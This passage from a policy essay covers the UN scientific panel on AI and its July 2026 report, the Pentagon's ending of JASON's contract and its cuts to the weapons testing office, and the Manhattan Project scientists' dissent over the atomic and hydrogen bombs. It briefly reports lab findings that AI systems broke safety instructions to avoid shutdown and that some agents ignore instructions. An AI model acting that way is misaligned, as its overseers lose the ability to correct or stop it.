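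The panel's supporters also said what they wanted from it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted it to treat helping countries with less expertise as a core issue. The European Union, which has its own expert panel under its AI law, stressed scientific independence.

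### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as co-chairs, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Most of its main conclusions in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concern speed, control and unequal power:

- AI's abilities are growing faster than governments can measure or regulate them. One study found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.
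- Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.
- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

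The panel also described large benefits. AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers use the results. Existing harms include AI-generated sexual abuse material and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, which the panel linked to several deaths.

Some of this was unwelcome to a government that wanted to lead the world in AI. The panel wrote that concentrating such power in a few companies and countries could undermine democratic accountability. It also found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, so governments depend on what companies choose to disclose. According to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*, the panel favoured independent, standardised assessments like those for aviation and medicines. That is close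 to a policy recommendation, which the panel's mandate does not allow.

The panel's conclusions agree with those of the International AI Safety Report, but the two are not wholly independent. Bengio leads both projects. Three other members of the UN panel, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on both editions of the safety report, and a fourth, Hoda Heidari, helped write the first. Both groups also mainly review research by others, so they often rely on the same experiments. The agreement still shows that people from many countries can accept the same account. The panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" and does not claim that every member endorses every point.

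The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations, but in the UN's press release, Guterres urged all leaders to act on the evidence without delay (United Nations, 2026). Ressa said that the risks to humanity as a species were too high, which went further than the report's balanced summary. Readers who learned of the findings through such statements could easily mistake a review of research for advocacy.

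### The meeting in Geneva

The panel took its findings to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for all 193 member states. The General Assembly had designed the meeting so that governments did not have to accept the findings or reply to them, and its resolution asked the meeting's chairs only for a summary. The chairs of the second dialogue are to handle negotiations on "common understandings". Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, says that dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

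The February vote gives a clearer picture of what governments wanted from the panel. China and the developing countries had asked for attention to unequal access, and the July report covers it at length. This could reflect political influence, but a panel with members from every region might well have chosen the subject anyway, and the figures on computing power support its importance. Publishing the panel's working rules, as Britain requested, would help outsiders judge whether politics influenced the choice.

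A government that disliked the UN's evidence could also put its effort into a forum with more congenial members. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Geneva meeting as one of several within about six weeks. The G7 had invited the heads of leading AI companies to its summit in France, and China was preparing a conference in Shanghai while building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Lovelace had already told the Assembly that the United States would work with "like-minded nations".

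### Would line-by-line approval have kept the United States in?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives governments much more control. Their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. Scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters without line-by-line approval.

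| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The secretary-general proposes and the General Assembly appoints | A bureau of scientists elected by governments |
| Who settles the wording | The chair | The panel | Governments for the summary, authors for the chapters |
| What a government can do about a sentence it dislikes | Comment on the draft, then ask for a footnote | Speak in the General Assembly | Withhold approval |
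| Usual interval | One year, with shorter updates | One year | Five to seven years for a full assessment |

The argument for having governments approve the summary is that it makes their own officials read every sentence and defend their objections to other countries. A government that has approved the summary cannot easily claim that the scientists got it wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for the developing countries, argues that climate science shows governments can act together when scientists have enough freedom to be credible and governments have enough of a role to pay attention.

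The drawback of government approval is weaker wording. In 2014, governments removed from an IPCC summary several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the charts would count against them in negotiations. The material remained in the longer report, which few ministers read.

Approving a report has also bound governments less than the argument suggests. In October 2018 they approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave dozens of international organisations, including the IPCC. A government can therefore withdraw its support under either system, and under the IPCC's it may already have edited the text.

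Government approval would also delay reports on AI. Writing on the first safety report finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those of any earlier model, and Bengio added a note about them under his own name. Under the IPCC's rules, adding a passage to the summary would require every government's consent. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows between three and eight times in a year, so a report delayed a year for approval would describe an older generation of systems.

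The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which a council could amend the annual report's wording by a two-thirds majority, and members who disagreed could add footnotes. Working groups would publish their own reports first, so readers could see what the council had changed. These rules would stop one hostile government from blocking a sentence. They would probably not have kept the United States involved, since a government that loses a vote by 117 to 2 is unlikely to feel bound by the result.

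The second safety report benefited from not needing governments' approval. If every line had needed American consent in January 2026, officials who were about to withdraw could have delayed the text or demanded changes as a condition of staying. Instead, the report came out on 3 February, in time for the summit in India later that month, with the finding about unreliable tests intact. A remaining weakness of the system is that American officials, who commented on drafts and then withheld their support, may have influenced the wording without taking responsibility for it. The 2024 rules do not require anyone to publish governments' comments. The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts along with the authors' replies, and the safety report could do the same without giving governments a veto.

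The UN panel is vulnerable despite its independence from editing. It depends on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly will appoint its next members. The Assembly can also decide whether the panel continues, during the session that opens in September 2027.

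## The Pentagon's outside scientists and its independent weapons testers

Two American bodies that judge military plans from outside the chain of command depend on the Pentagon, much as the UN's panel on AI depends on the General Assembly, which can decide not to continue it. JASON, a group of academic scientists, works under a contract that its sponsor can let lapse. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to report on whether weapons work. The Pentagon dropped JASON in 2019, and in 2025 it cut the test office by more than half.

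### JASON and its contract

JASON has advised the government since 1960. Its members, many of them anonymous, choose new members and work on both classified and unclassified questions. MITRE, a non-profit company, manages the group. According to Lobner's history of the contract, the Pentagon held a five-year master contract with MITRE, and any agency could commission a JASON study by adding an order to it and paying. Every study therefore relied on the Pentagon's contract, even when another agency paid.

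In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, stopped funding JASON because the group refused to admit members DARPA had picked. Another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. Although the dispute was not about any scientific finding, a sponsor that picks its advisers can avoid much unwelcome advice without blocking a report.

JASON's study of AI for the Defense Department mostly fit the department's plans. The Pentagon was counting on AI for an advantage over rival powers, and JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) agreed that AI was very important to the Pentagon's work. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017), the study distinguished AI that performs particular tasks from artificial general intelligence, meaning a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals. The scientists thought artificial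 general intelligence was at most a small part of what mattered to the Pentagon. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that they called fears of a threat to humanity "uninformed" at best.

The scientists were more worried about testing than about general AI. They doubted that engineers could verify neural networks with the methods used for ordinary software, and thought this might be an obstacle to using them in weapons. That warning has held up better than their confidence about general AI, given the UN panel's evidence that some AI agents already ignore instructions.

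On 28 March 2019, three days before the master contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled its plans for a new one. The news came out on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing with the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, called the decision a startling blow to independent scientific advice.

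The Pentagon said it no longer needed the group's advice, according to International Business Times' *Will JASON Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics' Contract*. Gizmodo's *Secretive Group of Elite Scientists Saved From Pentagon Budget Cuts* noted that the Pentagon also tried to present the decision as a way to save money. Leone (2019), in *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*, described a letter in which 28 members of Congress asked for an explanation but set no deadline. No particular study is known to have provoked the decision. The AI study is an unlikely cause because it was two years old, already public and broadly supportive.

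JASON survived because it had customers besides the Pentagon. The National Nuclear Security Administration had three JASON studies under way, on ageing plutonium, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment (Gaulkin, *A golden reprieve for JASON*, 2019). It gave the group a contract that ran until the end of January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). Congress then directed the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2020, to seek a new contract with JASON. In 2024 the group reported to the National Science Foundation on protecting research from foreign interference.

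### Two readers for every report

The test office has a stronger legal position. Congress created it in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, the director's reports go directly to both the defence secretary and Congress, as Defense-Aerospace's *DoD Director of Operational Test and Evaluation FY 2018 Annual Report* (2019) explains. A secretary who dislikes a finding therefore can't lawfully keep it from Congress, which votes on the weapon's budget. If an annual report contains restricted material, the director must also send Congress a public version.

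The office oversees operational tests, in which military users try a weapon under conditions close to combat, and live-fire tests, which measure the damage a weapon does or can survive. The armed services run most of these tests. The office's action officers, each responsible for particular weapons, judge whether the tests were adequate and what they showed.

AI makes that job harder because an update can change how a system behaves after it has passed its tests. In December 2024 the office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Before the cut, DOT&E had warned that software and AI models were too complex to test adequately in dedicated operational tests alone. It wanted to use data from a system's whole life, including development.

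### The order of May 2025

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He put its senior civilian leaders on leave, gave contracting officers a week to end the work of its contract staff, and appointed a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, to perform the director's duties. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

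Published figures for the staff before the cut differ. The number of people then in post comes from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counts authorised posts instead. The number of contract staff comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025).

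| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in post | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | Limit of 45 |
| Authorised civilian posts, added up from GAO's appendix | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Contract staff | 100 to 200 | None, until the office could request some after 60 days |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Senator Warren's office (2026) and several news reports, citing GAO, put the starting number of civilian posts at 126, which would make the cut about three-quarters. The figure may differ from 89 because the two counts use different dates or definitions.

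Cutting the 59 civil service posts in GAO's appendix would save only about $15 million a year, even at $250,000 each, so most of the promised saving had to come from elsewhere, presumably from contracts. Many of these were with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that analysed test results and kept the raw data. When its work stopped, the office's staff lost access to test data for about two months.

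GAO found that action officers now had more weapons to cover, or weapons in fields they didn't know. The officers told GAO this raised the risk that troops would receive equipment with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified this risk but no case of it happening. Some programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than for lack of staff.

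Critics in Congress were mostly Democrats. Senator Jack Reed called the cut "reckless and damaging". Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in October 2025 that there was no evidence the department had assessed the cut's effects. A former Trump official doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could carry out the office's legal duties. The defence authorisation act for 2026 then required the secretary to request enough money for the director to perform those duties. By May 2026 the department had not given Congress an analysis to justify the cut.

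### Punishment or economy?

No public evidence ties the cut to a particular finding. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, found it suspicious that the Pentagon had weakened the office before asking for a much larger budget. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), he suggested that officials expected Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, to do badly in realistic tests. The timing is consistent with his theory, since Trump had presented the plan a week before Hegseth's order. But Murphy offered no document or witness to support it, and the tests had not yet happened.

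More evidence suggests that the order was part of a general reduction. DefenseScoop described it as part of the administration's campaign against wasteful and duplicate spending across the government. The Pentagon later told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, which led that campaign, had taken part in its internal review.

However, saving money doesn't fully explain why the cut was so deep. Hegseth cut the office's budget by nearly 80%, and his stated reasons included faster weapons delivery as well as cost. That November he announced a wider overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, a late weapon can endanger troops as much as a faulty one. An office that looks for faults before a weapon enters service was bound to conflict with that policy, whatever its latest report contained.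 The office most likely lost staff as part of a general reduction, and lost so many because its work slowed the official plan.

### What the office reports about AI now

The office kept reporting after the cut. In his introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, Quade wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. He also promised to help Hegseth buy weapons faster, partly by combining tests that developers and the military had run separately. The office had argued before the cut for using more than dedicated tests, so the promise is more than a concession to Hegseth. Combined testing saves time, but it makes the office rely more on data from the people whose work it judges.

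The report says little in its introduction about the dangers of AI and more about what testers lack. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the report, calls for:

- staff who understand software integration and data analysis, so that they can measure the risk of AI-enabled systems
- simulated test ranges for autonomous systems
- more expertise in how attackers and defenders use AI in cyber operations.

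The office also planned to study what expertise the Pentagon's test workforce lacked after its recent reductions. Hegseth had appointed Quade in the same order that imposed the cut, and Quade thus published evidence that the cut might have gone too far.

On 30 July 2026 the new director, Amy Henninger, ended easy public access to that report and the previous 25 years of unclassified annual reports by moving them to a network that requires a military identity card. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised to inform the public about problems with weapons "to the maximum extent possible".

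The department's worry is reasonable, since an AI system can search thousands of pages for patterns that a person would miss. But it is a better reason to cut sensitive details from new reports than to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. On 17 August POGO, a watchdog group, found that many of the old reports were still on the same website for anyone who knew the address, and it posted its own collection. It also argued that the removal appears to break federal laws that require an unclassified report to be produced and published online. Calling the removal suppression would require proof that officials objected to the findings, and nobody has produced any.

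### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Hegseth's plans for AI leave testers even less time. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive requirements not written into law. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfectly aligned models. He also wanted new contracts to allow any lawful use of a model, which led to a dispute with Anthropic.

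A good argument for this timetable is that models improve so quickly that a year of testing would leave soldiers with an outdated one. Many military uses, such as summarising documents, also carry less risk than choosing targets. But AISI's deepest tests of a model can take several weeks, not counting trials with real troops and equipment. JASON's doubts about verification are also relevant to the timetable, but the Pentagon doesn't have to ask the group whether they still hold. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following the president's instructions on terminology, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

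The test office can insist on being heard only where the law gives it a role. Much new technology reaches the military through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such projects, and its staff feared that the services would use the route to avoid tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these projects. Unless the law changes, an AI system acquired this way could reach troops without the office examining it.

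### A statute against a contract

The Pentagon ended JASON's contract by letting it expire, with three days' notice and no duty to explain. It could not end the test office the same way. Hegseth had to leave a director in place, the office still had to report in March 2026, and Congress could judge what remained of the office against a standard set in law. Other bodies also have a legal right to report, but few have one that lets them bypass the head of their own department.

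But the statute did not fix the size of the office, so Hegseth could cut most of its funding while saying he was protecting its "core statutory function". JASON was in one respect safer because another agency could pay for its work, whereas the test office's budget goes through the secretary whose weapons it evaluates. The 2026 act tries to close this gap by requiring a "sufficient" budget request. Critics can now cite a law, but the secretary still first judges what is sufficient. A minimum number of staff, or a list of programmes the office must oversee, would be harder to dispute, although either could become outdated as the Pentagon changes what it buys.

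## The atomic scientists of 1945 to 1954, whose laboratories belonged to the state

JASON's members had university posts to fall back on when the Pentagon dropped them in 2019. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had less freedom to disagree with their sponsor, because the US government controlled their laboratories, paid for their work and decided whom they could talk to about it. Some still advised against official plans. In June 1945 a group in Chicago opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan, and in October 1949 the government's senior advisers on nuclear science opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government went ahead with both plans. Most of the papers are now public, so outsiders can follow these disputes more closely than the recent ones about AI.

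### The case against a surprise attack

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Leo Szilard, chief physicist at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wanted to know what the bomb was now for. As Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences*, the White House sent him to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes said that Congress would expect results for the two billion dollars already spent, and that American military power might make Russia easier to manage. He also said that, according to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, Russia had no uranium.

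Byrnes was President Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, a small group under the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that was considering how to use the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee met on 31 May and discussed and rejected a demonstration. Members feared that the bomb might be a dud, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. They recommended an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson gave Truman this recommendation on 6 June.

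Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, briefed his scientists on these conclusions. Seven of them, led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck, finished a reply on 11 June. Szilard, one of the seven, thought Compton had set up the committee to calm the army, which was furious about the visit to Byrnes.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that the United States could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons. It said that British scientists already knew most of the basic facts, that Russian scientists had understood them since 1940, and that Russia was so large that it almost certainly had uranium. A bigger stockpile would not protect American cities either, because nuclear war gave a huge advantage to whoever struck first. The only real protection was an international agreement with inspections, and other countries would have to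 trust the United States enough to sign it. They would find that hard if the United States had secretly built an atomic bomb and then suddenly used it on a city.

The committee therefore wanted to reveal the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the wartime allies. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States could still use the bomb, provided the allies and the American public approved.

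Franck and colleagues also wrote that if an agreement was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. Keeping the bomb secret could give the United States the five or six years it needed to build a large stockpile. But they admitted that the public might not pay for a weapon it had never seen, and that leaks could set off the race anyway.

### The government's own scientists reply

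Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save and the warning its use would give the world about future wars. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

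The Interim Committee's own scientific panel gave its opinion on 16 June. Its members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed, and advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

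Franck's committee cared most about an agreement after the war, while the panel gave more weight to ending the war. A demonstration that failed to impress Japan's government could still have made an agreement with the Soviet Union easier to reach. The panel did consider international relations, but it leaned towards the view of colleagues who thought that using the bomb would improve them.

Historians can't be sure that Stimson read the Franck Report, but he did get its main arguments in a memorandum from his assistant George Harrison on 26 June, as Burr (2005) documents in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. By then the Interim Committee had already reaffirmed its recommendation. On 27 June one of its members, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, dissented and proposed warning Japan first. The advice reached the people around Truman late, and at least one of them came to share some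 of its concerns, but no document shows that the report reached Truman himself.

It is also unclear how much Truman had left to decide. Burr describes a long dispute in which some historians hold that Truman chose between real alternatives and others that he only declined to override an existing plan. The historian Alex Wellerstein's documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility* include an interview from about 1963 in which Groves said there had never been a formal paper in which the president ordered the bomb's use. This made it harder for dissenting scientists to know when to object and to whom.

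### How the forecasts turned out

Franck's committee expected the arms race to start no later than the morning after the bomb's first appearance. It thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But the Interim Committee had heard similar estimates from the project's industrial contractors, who put the American lead at three to ten years, so the two committees disagreed less about the forecast than about how to respond to it.

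The Chicago scientists underestimated the bomb's power. They expected a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years. Five weeks after they made that prediction, the first test, in New Mexico, produced an explosion that Groves estimated at 15,000 to 20,000 tons. The army kept the project's laboratories apart, and the Chicago group evidently did not know what Los Alamos expected. Its doubt that the first bombs could break Japan's resistance rested partly on this underestimate.

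Nobody can test the committee's main claim, that restraint would have made an agreement possible. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected its terms. Franck's supporters can blame the distrust that Hiroshima caused for the rejection. But Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project, and Stalin had his own programme, so a demonstration might have changed little. Japan did not surrender until the United States had dropped a second bomb and the Soviet Union had declared war, so an explosion on an empty island would probably not have been enough by itself. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought the scientists' call for a long-range policy on nuclear weapons was still unanswered sixty years later.

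### Szilard's petition

By July Szilard no longer expected to persuade the government, but he wanted scientists to put their moral objections on record. He wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb at that stage of the war. Fifty-nine people signed the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). Most chemists refused to sign, telling Szilard that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took.

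Szilard then softened the text. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), he and 69 others accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if it published its surrender terms and Japan refused them. The signatories ranged from Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, to research assistants and a technician. Another 67 people signed a petition at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gest, who signed there, recalled in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that scientists at both sites had held meetings about the future of atomic energy.

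Szilard wanted to bypass the army, but some colleagues insisted on official channels. The editors of his memoir traced what happened next:

- On 19 July Szilard asked Compton to forward the petition.
- On 24 July Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's officers, and asked for speed. He enclosed a poll of 150 scientists, in which the most popular option, with 46% of the votes, was a military demonstration in Japan and then another chance to surrender.
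- On 25 July Nichols delivered the papers to Groves.
- On 1 August Groves had a messenger take them to Stimson's office.
- On 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima. Truman was on a ship in the Atlantic and had not seen the petition.

R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave the official explanation in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that forwarding the petition would have served "no useful purpose" because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the president was out of the country. The second reason is weak, because a courier could have taken the petition to Potsdam, where Truman was meeting Churchill and Stalin. Groves's own report on the bomb test, written on 18 July, reached Stimson there by courier by 21 July. But no document shows why Groves kept the petition for a week, so delay is easier to prove than suppression.

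The evidence that Groves suppressed the petition is stronger for the period after Hiroshima. Szilard got an officer's agreement to declassify it and told the White House that he planned to publish it. Groves then wanted it made secret again. When Szilard demanded a reason in writing, an intelligence officer sent him a three-page letter stamped "Secret". The officer said he could not know Groves's reasons, but assumed that the general did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. The reason he offered therefore concerned what the petition revealed about opinion, not about bombs. The government declassified the petition in July 1957.

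Army censors also edited the Franck Report before Rabinowitch could publish it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) lists eight changes they required. Some concerned technical matters such as thorium, a possible source of bomb material. Others removed purely political arguments, including the warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chance of an agreement. The censors blotted out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein did not decipher it until 2014. In it, the committee worried that other nations would see the United States as a "nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not certain of the word "nascent".

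### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the weapons laboratories from the army. Congress gave it a General Advisory Committee of nine outside experts, appointed by the president, so dissenting scientists had an official way to give advice that Franck had lacked. Oppenheimer, who had sided with the government in 1945, became the committee's chairman.

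After the Soviet test of August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others pressed for a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". It would use an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC asked the committee whether to make the Super an urgent priority. Over several days in late October, the members heard from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, intelligence officials and two weapons physicists.

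The General Advisory Committee's (1949) report to the AEC set out the points on which all the members present agreed, and attached their separate opinions on what to do. They all opposed an all-out effort to build the Super and wanted more and better atomic bombs instead. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but they had no proof that it would work. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* notes that developing it would take resources from atomic weapons that could already deter a Soviet attack.

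Six members signed the majority opinion, written by James Conant, the president of Harvard. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its power was suited mainly to killing civilians. In the text published as Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), they wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They thought the United States should never build it and could set an example by holding back. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they believed American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

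Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate, wrote the minority opinion. They condemned the weapon more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

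The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had signed the Franck Report in 1945, but this time he wrote to Oppenheimer that, much as he disliked the idea, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

### Truman hears the advice and rejects it

The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, and two of the other four commissioners agreed with the committee. On 9 November Lilienthal sent Truman the commission's memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal 1949). He had not given copies to the secretaries of state and defence, but he enclosed two extra copies in case Truman wanted to send them.

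Supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union would probably build one whatever America did, and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the moral objection, saying it was folly to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and decided to go ahead. He announced the same day that work on it would continue.

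Unlike the petition of 1945, this advice reached the president. Truman had nearly three months to consider it, and Lilienthal could object to him in person. The public had far less opportunity to weigh the arguments because the committee's reasoning was secret, although a senator had let slip on television in November 1949 that the United States was working on such a bomb. A few sentences of the report came out in 1954, when Oppenheimer read them aloud at his security hearing and the AEC published the transcript. The government released almost the whole report in 1974.

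Later events partly supported both sides. The design under discussion in 1949 did not work, and the programme depended on a new idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. That month it also tested an atomic bomb with the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT, more than thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which supports the committee's view that atomic weapons could deter an attack. But the Soviet Union had started its own hydrogen bomb research before Truman decided, and it tested a full two-stage weapon in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This makes the majority's hope of leading by example look unrealistic. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested might have failed too, but trying it would have delayed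 the United States only slightly.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained an AEC consultant with a security clearance. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while the AEC investigated. Nichols, the officer who had passed on Szilard's petition and was now the AEC's general manager, signed the charges that December.

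Most of Nichols's allegations concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, many of whom the army had known about when it cleared him during the war. The last concerned his advice. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, kept opposing it after Truman's decision to develop it, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

A three-man board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance case in April and May 1954. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, and the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer could use secret files that the defence could not see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority accepted his right to an opinion on the hydrogen bomb but still counted his lack of enthusiasm for it against him.

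On 29 June the AEC upheld the result by four votes to one. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had been in the minority when the commissioners split over the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The commissioners dropped Oppenheimer's advice as a reason and relied on his character and associations. They had some grounds, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union, but the AEC had known about the lie when it cleared him in 1947. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the ruling did little for security, but it showed other scientists that they could lose their clearances if they opposed official policy.

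Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department is a successor to the AEC, annulled the decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had apparently been less concerned with protecting secrets than with discrediting Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear weapons.

### What the state controlled as owner

The government had four main means of controlling scientists in its own laboratories:

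- **Clearances.** Without one, a scientist could not do secret work or see the evidence. Officials could also investigate anyone who held one. While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser in search of material against him, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* records. He found nothing he could use. In August 1949 the Senate voted to have the FBI investigate everyone on an AEC fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1949).
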